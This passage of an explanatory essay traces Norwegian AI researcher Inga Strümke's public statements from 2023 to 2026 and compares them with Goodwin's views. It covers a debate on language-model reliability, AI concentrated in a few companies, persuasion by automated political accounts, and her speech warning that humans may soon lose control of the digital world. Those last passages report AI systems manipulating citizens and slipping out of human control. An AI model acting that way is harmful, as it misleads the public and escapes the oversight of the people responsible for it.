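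Goodwin and Strümke discussed the subject on 24 November 2023, in episode 83 of the podcast "Vett og vitenskap". The other guests were Klas Pettersen of the research consortium NORA and Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who also writes on philosophy. The host, Einevoll, describes the 110-minute episode only as a conversation about opportunities and risks, which doesn't show where the four agreed. Strümke's own statements are a better guide to her position.

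Strümke has a doctorate in particle physics and is an associate professor at NTNU. Her 2023 book won the Brage Prize, a major Norwegian literary award. Its main concerns are much like Goodwin's. The publisher's page for the English edition, *Machines That Think*, lists them as hidden bias in AI systems, accountability, misinformation and the difficulty of regulation.

By 2026 Strümke was describing a more capable technology. A headline from 18 July in *Inga Strümke*, an interview for Digi.no (Trong-Johansen, 2026), quotes her as calling AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, far better than most master's students. The headline doesn't specify the tasks, but her description is still stronger than "narrow", the word Goodwin used for present AI two months later.

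Strümke also distrusts the answers language models give. At Arendalsuka in August 2026 she argued with John Markus Lervik, founder of the software company Cognite, about how reliable a system built on a language model can become. Strümke said such a system remains probabilistic, so the same question can produce different answers. Lervik replied that companies can remove this uncertainty by taking the answers from their own controlled data. Ruud (2026), in *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver*, sided mostly with Lervik, using the example of a question about how much a customer owes. The model interprets the question, the accounting system returns 143,762 kroner, and only the wording around the number varies.

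Ruud runs an AI company and wants businesses to buy such systems, but his example is a good one. Strümke's objection could still apply, since the model can look up the wrong customer and present an accurate figure for somebody else. Ruud concedes that a search can find the wrong document, and he wants a person to make the final decision when the consequences are serious.

In the autumn Strümke spoke more about power than about errors. When she won Akademikerprisen, a prize for research and public communication, she described AI as the most powerful digital technology we have made, but neither magical nor impossible to understand. In kode24's *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen* (2026), she also pointed out that most leading AI research happens behind closed doors, so the public learns only what companies choose to reveal or what former employees say when they warn of an existential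 threat. She concluded that society needs researchers whom the industry does not control. METR's redacted report, a month later, was an example of the secrecy she had described.

In her acceptance speech on 22 October, in Akademikerne's *Inga Strümke*, she described how AI could harm democracy. She argued that democracy has depended on persuasion taking time, skill and labour, and on citizens sharing roughly the same picture of the world. Language models make persuasion easy, and personalised content lets everyone live with the version of reality they like best. As an example, she said that many political accounts on X went silent after Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centres. This suggests that the accounts were automated, but not necessarily that they used language models, since older and simpler bots would have gone silent too.

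Strümke also went further than Goodwin on control in the speech. She called AI a native of the digital world and thought it was probably only a matter of time before we no longer control that world. Goodwin had said a month earlier that we are nowhere near robots that take over the world. The two statements are compatible, because people could lose control of online debate and digital services long before any robot threatened them physically. But hers conveys more urgency, and she added that we may not have much room to make mistakes or to wait and see.

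Goodwin and Strümke both want people to focus on what AI is already doing to society. Strümke often says the technology is less frightening than the system it operates in. Better software could fix some of the problems Goodwin named in September 2026, such as bias. Strümke's main worry is that a few companies own the models, which would be true even if every model worked perfectly.
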